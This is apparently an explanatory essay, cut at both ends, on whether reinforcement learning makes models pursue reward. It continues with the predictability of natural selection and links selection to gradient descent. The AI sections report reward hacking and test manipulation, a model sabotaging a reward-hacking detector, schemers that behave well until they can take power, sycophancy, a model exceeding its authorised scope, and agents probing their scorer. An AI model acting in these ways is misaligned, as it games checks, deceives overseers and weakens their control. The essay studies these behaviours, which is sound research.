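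Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from R. If a solution earns 0.5 and the model has solved the problem every time, the baseline is also 0.5, so the difference is zero and the weight stops changing. An action that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement, but its probability can still change because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and different actions share weights.

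The starting probability therefore has a large effect on how long training takes. With η = 0.1, following the average change gives these times until the model hard-codes half the time:

| Starting probability of hard-coding | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 270 |
| 1% | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 |

In all three cases, the rewards correctly predict where training would end if it ran forever, but not whether a run of 5,000 steps will get there.

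### The argument that reward is not the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward only changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. In Turner's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Many people expected very capable agents to become reward optimisers, and Turner argued that they had misread what reward does. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the environment.

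His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these updates. It has never been reinforced for thinking about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. Likewise, if the room had blue walls, nobody would expect the robot to end up wanting blue walls, although they were also present at every reward.

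Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting high reward. If the only rewarded state is reaching a red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require the agent to keep trying every action, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The table of starting probabilities shows a milder form of the problem, since an action that is rare at the start can stay rare for a whole run.

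Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. For example, suppose a robot's tendency to act is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ is 1 when it sees rubbish and h₂ is 1 when it expects a button press. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so expecting a press has no influence on what the robot does. If both features equal 1 when the robot acts and earns reward, the gradient is the same for both weights, and both grow by the same amount. The update strengthens h₂ even though it played no part in the decision, because it was active and a larger w₂ would have favoured the action.

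A network that already represents expected reward may start to act on it, even if it never has before. Turner's argument is much stronger for a network without that representation, such as a small agent trained from random weights, than for a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning.

### Does selection favour models that think about reward?

In a comment under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Rewards almost never match the intended task perfectly, so a model can nearly always gain from the difference. He argued that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find the model with the lower loss. Lukas Finnveden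 gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

This objection gives a reason to treat the things that accompany reward differently. Blue walls can be present at every reward without helping the robot earn more of it, whereas reasoning about the scorer helps whenever the scorer makes mistakes. The size of this advantage matters because the average change in the two-action model is proportional to the difference in reward. If reasoning about reward earned only 0.01 more than doing the task, its probability would take about 110,000 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, instead of 2,200. This comparison is only a rough guide because real strategies share most of their weights, but it suggests that Christiano's argument is strongest where cheating earns much more reward and the model already tries it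 sometimes.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that early in training both reward and task completion accompany success, so an agent could come to want either or both. An agent that first came to want task completion, and understood its situation, might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Turner illustrates this with an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it care less about raspberries, it could stay out of the maze. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would seek the blueberry. He expected EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans ahead, to do so. Nobody in the exchange reported running the test, and the result probably depends on whether the agent chooses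 by predicted reward or by values it learned earlier.

### When the network learns to learn

The independent writer Gwern Branwen instead objected that a model-free update can produce a network that itself learns from reward. When only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the experimenter then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever.

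The same policy gradient update can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory, to track which lever gives reward. During training, the network receives its past rewards as input, and the levers are swapped from time to time. After a swap, the trained network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one, even with its weights frozen.

This shows that a trained model may pursue reward even if the update rule doesn't represent reward. It doesn't establish that the network meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because pulling the rewarded lever is also the task. To test that, an experimenter would have to separate getting reward from doing the task, for example by letting the network display a false reward to itself.

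Gwern also pointed to systems that plan, such as the board-game program AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves using a learned estimate of who will win. With enough search, the actual results of the game correct the errors in that estimate, so Gwern considers reward the target of the whole system. Turner disagreed, because in practice most of the program's strength comes from the learned estimate. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice, because the reward function predicts a system's behavior better the more the system uses the reward itself in its search.

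### Cheating on the task and wanting the reward

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, for example by hard-coding test results, and some people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi called one model's manipulation of unit tests a real-life example of reward-seeking. He still endorsed the essay's basic point that it isn't true by definition that models pursue reward, and said reward-seeking is entirely compatible with it.

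In December 2025, Turner responded by separating two behaviours that people call reward hacking. Specification gaming means finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers. Reward optimisation means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. He argued that almost all reward hacking observed so far was specification gaming. In one Anthropic experiment that trained a model on progressively worse forms of cheating, the model rewrote its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

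That low rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model may never have thought of tampering. Its written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could reflect a real preference, a step towards some other goal, loose wording, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in stories. In 2022, he thought reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before an agent could know what reward was. Language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so he now considers reward optimisation more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

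Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model treats these possibilities as competing explanations of the same training behaviour. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names three main candidates:

| Kind of model | What it wants | What to expect if it becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | New and creative ways of getting the reward |
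| Schemer | Power later, for which it must first survive training | Good behaviour until it can take power |
| Kludge | A collection of things that earned reward in training | Little ability to pursue strategies unlike those in training |

Ideal versions of all three would act the same way in training, including cheating whenever cheating increases reward. Reward data from training therefore can't be used to distinguish them, and a forecast needs either assumptions about which is easier to learn or tests in new situations. The model also leaves out the effects of a system's own reflection, which, according to the post, might matter more than selection. The post also predicts that motivations will keep changing during deployment as AI systems gain memory and communicate with one another.

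### Reward hacking that spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested what else a model learns when it earns reward by cheating. The researchers taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on coding tasks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

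The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to getting code to pass, for example by cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent.

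Sabotaging a detector could help a model whose goal is reward, because the detector might stop it from cheating. But cooperating with malicious users wouldn't obviously earn it any reward, and a collection of narrow coding tricks wouldn't explain that cooperation either. The spread to other kinds of misbehavior looks more like the emergent misalignment that followed fine-tuning on insecure code.

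The most informative comparison changed only the instructions. With a training prompt that described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward function and the cheating were the same, so no one could have predicted the difference from either. The policy-gradient formula allows for this difference because the gradient is of log π(a | x), and x includes the instruction.

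The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and made the tricks easy to find, so the study shows what can follow from learned cheating but doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Inoculation prompting

In this method, called inoculation prompting, researchers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave the request out at test time. Two teams published papers on it in October 2025. Both used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers instead of reward, which made it easier to keep the behaviour constant while changing the prompt.

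In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on Python problems. Every training answer passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. In the inoculated runs, the prompt included an instruction to write code that worked only on that test. After training, the researchers asked the model for ordinary solutions and checked them against the visible test and two hidden ones. All four inoculation prompts reduced cheating compared with normal training. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though it had been trained only on cheating answers. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the change of prompt between training and testing doesn't explain the result by itself.

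They found similar effects in three other settings. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings in training and low ones in the test. The best prompt, which told the model to rate such reviews higher, recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading data. In another, a model learned to agree with users who were always right in training, and then agreed with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this, but changing the word to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

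Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, or on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets produced some broad misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced this misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt.

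The prompt's content mattered here too. For insecure code, a prompt that described the model as writing subtly faulty code worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the faults did not.

### Why asking for a behaviour can stop it spreading

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. A model with two weights illustrates how this could work. Its tendency to cheat is s + c when the training prompt is present and s when it is absent, and the same formula as before converts this tendency to a probability. Without the prompt, the model initially cheats 1% of the time. Each training step raises s and c equally, and training stops when the model cheats 99% of the time with the prompt.

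| Instruction added in training | Cheating on training prompts before training | Cheating without the instruction after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| An unrelated one | 1% | 50% |
| One that asks for cheating | 90% | 3% |

With the last prompt, the model already cheats most of the time, so s has to rise only a little. This account also predicts that longer training weakens the protection. If training continued until the model cheated 99.9% of the time, cheating without the instruction would rise from 3% to 10%. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports that more passes through the data weakened the protection in some cases.

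The picture implies that prompts which bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should prevent it better. Wichers and colleagues checked this across the prompts they had tried:

| Setting | Correlation between eliciting and preventing |
|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies on a forum | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with wrong users | 0.57 |
| Hard-coding, Mixtral model | 0.57 |
| Hard-coding, Qwen 2 base model | None to measure: no prompt elicited it |

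Developers can use this to make a rough forecast before training. The last row is a problem for the simple explanation, because the prompts worked well in that model even though they hadn't elicited any cheating before training. It was a base model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Perhaps it learned to during fine-tuning, and the prompt began to account for the cheating only then.

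Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving a model new associations. They first taught it to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to this data reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capital letters. So a prompt's effect can depend on an association the model learned earlier, and a forecast based only on the prompt's wording could miss that effect.

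Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers very rarely by default. Some system prompts about writing code also brought the misalignment back, although those prompts hadn't appeared in training and didn't ask for misaligned answers. They also mention work by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing an explanatory context from the training data increased reward hacking. In other work, Azarbal and colleagues found that changing the prompt during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

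### What developers' records add

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

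This explanation fits the theory, since people often like agreement and a policy gradient makes whatever they like more common. Someone who knew about the new reward could have predicted the direction of the change. But OpenAI's account doesn't compare the released model with an otherwise identical one trained without the thumbs ratings, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The account is better evidence about the forecasts OpenAI relied on. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

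In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests revealed the problem before release, but they observed the finished model, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour from the reward or the update rule. Because OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in public use.

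Motives are even harder to establish from such records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents involved in a security breach that July seemed to want mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A fitness-seeker might do this, but so might a kludge that had often earned reward by studying its tests. Telling them apart would require another experiment, such as giving the same agents a task in which knowing how the scorer worked could no longer affect their reward.

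## How far outcomes of natural selection can be predicted

Some people base their expectations about trained models on human evolution. The strength of that comparison depends partly on how well biologists can predict the results of natural selection. Selection occurs when individuals with one version of an inherited trait leave more offspring than those with another, so that version becomes more common. Biologists have formulas for the change over a single generation. Evidence about how predictable selection is over longer periods comes mostly from experiments with fast-growing organisms and comparisons between species.

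### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict how a trait will respond to selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the mean trait value of the selected parents minus the mean of the whole population. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response R is the change in the population's mean trait value from one generation to the next.

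Suppose a trait has a mean of 10 in a population and a breeder selects parents with a mean of 14, so the selection differential S is 4. If the heritability is 0.25, the response R is 1, and the next generation should have a mean of 11. The offspring don't inherit the rest of their parents' advantage, which came from causes such as better food.

In the wild, biologists have to work out S by looking at which animals survive and reproduce. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (2019) did this for the date when female red deer give birth. The heritability was 0.17, and females that gave birth earlier had more offspring over their lives, which made S −1.37 days. The breeder's equation predicted that births would become 1.45 days earlier over the 45-year study. When only females that died naturally were included, it predicted a shift of 2.04 days earlier, and when only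 females that people had culled were included, 0.11 days later. A change in culling could therefore change the prediction even if heritability stayed the same.

The breeder's equation also assumes that the trait itself causes the differences in reproduction. This is reasonable when a breeder chooses parents by that trait, but often isn't in natural populations. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) notes that the equation performs poorly in those populations.

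Researchers studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest. If their weight was the reason, genes for higher weight should also have improved survival. On a standardised scale, the slope of survival on weight was 0.108, but the slope for the genetic part of weight was −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.107. Weight and survival also rose and fell together within and between years, so good conditions may have improved both. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest genetic effect, but a forecast of how weight would evolve would have been unreliable if based only on the survival of heavy nestlings.

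### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published a more general formula for the change in a population's mean:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's trait value, and w is its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. Δz is the mean of its offspring minus its own value, and E is an average over all parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains the two terms:

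- Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive if parents with higher values tend to leave more offspring.
- E(wΔz) is the effect of transmission. It measures how far offspring differ from their parents on average, with more weight on parents that have more offspring.

The derivation starts from the offspring mean, which is E(w(z + Δz)) because each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w. Subtracting the parents' mean, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

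Suppose half of a population has the value 6, half has the value 14, and only the second half reproduces. The mean is 10, and w is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second. The covariance is ½(2 × 14) − 10 = 4, the same as the selection differential in the earlier example. If the offspring have a mean of 11, then Δz is −3 for the parents, and the second term is ½(2 × −3) = −3. The total change is 4 − 3 = 1.

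Both equations give a change of 1, but someone using the Price equation has to measure the offspring first. The breeder's equation uses heritability to predict how much of the parents' advantage will remain. Gardner therefore describes the Price equation as a mathematical identity rather than a prediction. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation is mainly valuable as a general definition of selection.

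Each equation covers one generation. As *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out, the covariance and the transmission term may be different in the next. Suppose bacteria of type A always leave twice as many offspring as those of type B, and the two types start out equally common:

| Generation | Share of type A | Increase by the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 16.7 points |
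| 1 | 66.7% | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 80.0% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 88.9% | 5.2 points |

The increases shrink because fewer and fewer type B bacteria are left to replace. Extending the first increase in a straight line would wrongly predict that type A makes up the whole population by generation 3. The correct forecast requires knowing that type A keeps its twofold advantage. In nature, a change of climate or competitors could remove that advantage, and a mutation could introduce a better type.

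### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one clone to see how repeatable their evolution would be. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers move 1% of each population every day into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later.

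The populations changed in similar ways, but the similarity depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Result across the 12 populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness in the experiment's liquid | Rose greatly in all, quickly at first and then more slowly |
| Cell size | Increased in all |
| Ability to use ribose, another sugar | Disappeared in all, through similar deletions of DNA |
| Mutated genes | At least three genes mutated in all, but usually not in the same places |
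| Mutation rate | Became much higher in half |
| Fitness on sugars they had not evolved on | Varied widely |

After 2,000 generations, the changes in fitness varied between populations about 100 times as much on maltose and lactose as on glucose. So someone who had studied only one population could have predicted the others' fitness on glucose fairly well, but not their exact mutations or their fitness on other sugars.

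The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 molecules of it for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present, but shortly before generation 31,500, a few cells in one population began to do so weakly. After generation 33,000, stronger citrate users became common and that population grew several-fold. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that none of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

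### Replaying the citrate population

The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. In the second case, the outcome would be historically contingent, meaning that it depended on events that might not have happened.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from 16 points in the same population's history and letting them evolve again in thousands of replays. If a single rare mutation was enough, bacteria from early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. Citrate users appeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. Blount reports that none appeared among 8.4 trillion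 cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations.

Earlier mutations had made the ability to use citrate in oxygen more likely to evolve, although it remained rare. Genome sequencing later showed that a duplication had placed a copy of an inactive citrate-transport gene next to a DNA switch that is active in oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the ability.

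Competition also seems to have contributed to the delay. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to use citrate was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. According to the 2018 review, mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial early on, so rare citrate users would have been outcompeted. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful, until later mutations made it slightly beneficial again. Predicting that any citrate user would spread would therefore have been wrong for much of the experiment.

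Some microbiologists reject the conclusion that citrate use was contingent. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) describes experiments in which a different strain of *E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only carbon source. The strain also evolved this ability within one or two transfers when the liquid contained glucose but the bacteria were transferred weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that makes citrate harder to exploit fully. Minnich and Hovde argue that if Lenski had used the other strain, all 12 populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly.

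These experiments show that the ability to use citrate isn't rare under all conditions, so its evolution in only one of twelve populations is weak evidence of how often innovations of this kind evolve elsewhere. They don't explain why late samples from Lenski's population produced citrate users when early samples under the same conditions did not. That difference is the main evidence for contingency, and both sides could be right about their own experiments.

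The replay method also showed that a forecast based on current fitness can pick the wrong lineage. In another of the 12 populations, one lineage eventually replaced a competitor that had been fitter earlier. Woods and colleagues restarted the competition from frozen samples and found that the eventual winners had been more likely to acquire strongly beneficial mutations.

### Convergence between species

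In 1989, Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment in which life's history starts again from some point in the past. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Simon Conway Morris argued in *Evolution* (2010) that evolution is predictable because unrelated lineages often evolve similar solutions, a pattern called convergence. One of his examples is the rotating motor that drives the tails of many microbes. The motor evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms.

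In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues agree that convergence is more common than most biologists once expected. But biologists identify convergence after the fact and rarely know how many lineages failed to evolve the same trait in similar conditions. For example, sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, which would make them highly predictable if six lineages faced conditions that favoured them, but not if 500 did. The review also lists animals without close counterparts elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus.

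Whether evolution repeats itself also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood. The woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Someone might have predicted that some animal would feed this way, but to predict its anatomy they would have needed to know whether its ancestors had beaks or hands.

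Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 laboratory studies. Populations that started out identical usually evolved in broadly similar ways, although they differed more in their genes than in their fitness. Similar outcomes became less likely the longer the founding populations had evolved apart. But selection can sometimes remove the effects of a short period of separate evolution. When researchers moved bacteria from Lenski's 12 populations onto maltose after 2,000 generations, the populations differed greatly in fitness at first. After another 1,000 generations, their fitness had become much more similar.

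*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) compared how old and recent genetic differences affect later evolution. The researchers took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three more versions of each by adding a beneficial mutation. All 16 types then evolved for 2,000 generations in four environments, with three replicates each. Both the original strain and the added mutation affected how fitness changed, but only the effects of the added mutation followed predictable patterns.

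### Organisms carry out adaptations

Predicting which traits will spread is different from predicting what an evolved organism will do. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms carry out adaptations and don't generally try to maximise their fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. The organism doesn't need to represent fitness, because it only has to respond to cues, such as a taste or a pattern of light, that used to go along with reproductive success.

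Such a cue is a proxy, and it can stop working when the environment changes. If the organism's response then harms its survival or reproduction, biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Mayflies, for example, lay their eggs in water, which they find partly by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported mayflies in Hungary mating above dry asphalt roads and laying eggs on them, where the eggs die. Asphalt polarises light similarly to water. Shiny black plastic sheets do too, and they attracted the mayflies, but white sheets didn't.

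Someone who knew that mayflies use polarised light as a cue could have predicted that they would mistakenly be attracted to roads and other dark, shiny surfaces. Later experiments found that solar panels attract them too. Assuming that mayflies act to maximise their fitness would have led to the wrong prediction, that they avoid roads. Natural selection explains why mayflies respond to polarised light, but predicting their behaviour near a new surface requires knowing how the response works.

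### The dispute over adaptationism

Explaining a trait as an adaptation requires knowing that selection favoured it for the effect in question. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that biologists too often took this for granted. They said that biologists divided an organism into separate traits, invented a story about the benefit of each, and replaced any story that failed with another. The spandrels of the title are the triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome in St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Any dome resting on such arches has these spaces, although the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that the spaces might seem designed for the mosaics. Traits can similarly be by-products. The human chin, for instance, may result from how different parts of the jaw grow rather than from any advantage of having a chin.

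Ernst Mayr replied in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983) that asking what a structure is for has led to many discoveries about how bodies work. He also considered it normal to test a second explanation after the first fails, and thought scientists should turn to chance only after adaptive explanations have failed, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance. This is a good argument for looking for functions, but it doesn't justify accepting an adaptive story that nobody has tested. The fairy-wren study tested a plausible one, that heavier nestlings survive because they are heavier, and the genetic data didn't support it.

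### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

An outcome that can be explained correctly afterward may not have been predictable beforehand. Blount and colleagues could trace the ability to use citrate to particular mutations because they knew which population to study and had its frozen ancestors. In 1988, nobody could have predicted which population would acquire the ability, or when. The replays did allow a limited prediction that samples from after generation 20,000 are more likely than earlier ones to produce citrate users, which Lenski's team could test again.

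Evolution can sometimes be predicted even when it is contingent on earlier events. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) found very similar evolution across populations, even though the benefit of many mutations depended on earlier ones. When a mutation is useful only after another has occurred, finding the earlier one makes the later one easier to predict. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that similar traits in different species often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes, so a forecaster may be able to name a likely gene without knowing which mutation will occur in it.

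Recent work on forecasting mostly aims at short periods and strong selection. *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* (2024) cites the repeatability of laboratory evolution as a reason to think short-term forecasts are possible, but adds that prediction becomes harder as strains diverge genetically, because a mutation's effect depends on the other genes present. The protein forecasts in *Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models* (2025) require selection strong enough to measure. If all variants of a protein are equally fit, the theory gives no reason to expect one over another.

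According to *When and how can we predict adaptive responses to climate change?* (2023), forecasts of adaptation should be better for traits that are under strong, direct selection and have a well-understood genetic basis. Whether a whole population will adapt quickly enough to survive remains uncertain, especially for the many species with little ecological data. The researchers polled for the paper were fairly optimistic about future forecasts, but that isn't evidence that the forecasts will be accurate. *Interdisciplinary approaches to predicting evolutionary biology* (2023) proposes working out a "prediction horizon" for evolving systems, a limit on prediction set by their interactions and the randomness of evolution.

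## When selection and gradient descent follow the same equation

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a score through many small changes. Gradient descent calculates the direction of each change, while mutations are random. Under some simplifying assumptions, though, selection among random mutations moves in the same direction as gradient descent on average.

### How random mutations add up to a gradient

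Let F(x) be the fitness of an organism whose genome is a list of numbers x. A mutation ε adds a small random number to each entry, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and so changes fitness by about ε · ∇F. Suppose the mutant replaces its parent with probability ½ + k ε · ∇F, where k is the strength of selection. The average step is then

E[ε(½ + k ε · ∇F)] = kσ²∇F

The ½ term averages to zero because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. In the other term, each component of ε has mean square σ² and is uncorrelated with the rest, so the term averages to kσ² times the gradient of fitness. If fitness is minus the loss, this is a step of gradient descent with learning rate kσ².

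For example, suppose a single weight θ is at 0 and the loss is (θ − 3)². A mutation of +0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.06, and a mutation of −0.01 raises it by about as much. With k = 1, selection keeps the +0.01 mutation 56% of the time and the −0.01 mutation 44% of the time. If both mutations are equally likely to occur, the average step is ½(0.0056 − 0.0044) = 0.0006. The slope at 0 is −6, so gradient descent with η = 0.0001 takes the same step.

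The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- The fitness function never changes.
- One parent competes with one mutant. A larger population behaves the same way if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises.
- Individuals don't exchange genes.

### A test on small networks

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived a similar result for an acceptance rule from physics. The rule adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of a network's weights and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL). For small mutations, this amounts to gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus noise. When β is infinite, the rule rejects every change that raises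 the loss. The average step still points along the negative gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ regardless of the gradient's size.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. Individual selection runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some differences in the largest weights. This close match required very small mutations. The researchers compared all 90 weights after a million steps of gradient descent and ten million attempted mutations in each selection run. They also found a close match for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs. Large enough mutations broke the match.

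With β = 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and only their average matched it. Smaller mutations wouldn't fix this, because the average progress per step and the variance of the noise are both proportional to σ², so a run accumulates just as much noise by the time it has made a given amount of progress. Under the strict rule, progress is proportional to σ, so smaller mutations do help.

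Averaging the weights over runs also doesn't give a network that selection would produce. If noise sent half the runs into one valley of the loss and half into another, the average weights could lie on the ridge between them.

### What breaks the match

In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a random mutation is unrelated to the gradient. For the network with 7,489 weights, the strict rule makes average progress of 0.4σ per attempt, while the random part of the step has a root-mean-square length of about 61σ. Progress adds up while random steps partly cancel, but on a constant slope it would take about 23,500 attempts for the total progress to equal the root-mean-square length of the combined random steps.

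Chance also affects which mutations spread through a population, which is called genetic drift. Suppose each carrier of a new mutation leaves a random (Poisson) number of offspring that averages 1.01, while everyone else averages 1. The mutation still dies out about 98% of the time.

Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so selection acts on each mutation alongside a changing set of others. The average change can still follow the gradient if mutations are too small to affect one another's benefit. Real mutations often affect one another, as the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's bacteria showed.

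A trait's fitness can change as the population changes. When females are rare, parents who produce daughters tend to have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as females become common. The loss function on a fixed dataset doesn't change during training, but a similar change occurs when a program learns a game by playing against itself, because its opponent changes as it learns.

Selection changes genomes, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. A genome influences how a brain grows and learns, but offspring don't inherit the connections their parents' brains learned. In this respect a genome is more like a training recipe than a set of trained weights.

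Some critics think the correspondence is too idealised to matter. They point out that SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, so it isn't distributed like random mutations. They also expect a real population to split into separate lineages rather than follow one path. Defenders reply that momentum and Adam depart from plain gradient descent too, and that selection still pushes systematically up the local fitness slope. This is a fair defence of the broad claim that both processes improve a score locally, but it doesn't help predict which solution selection will reach, because even switching from gradient descent to Adam can change which solution is reached.

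### What all improving rules have in common

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved a much more general result. Let y = −∇L be the downhill direction and g the direction in which some learning rule moves the weights. A small step lowers the loss if g · y > 0, which means that the two directions are less than 90° apart. Shoji and colleagues showed that any such update can be written as

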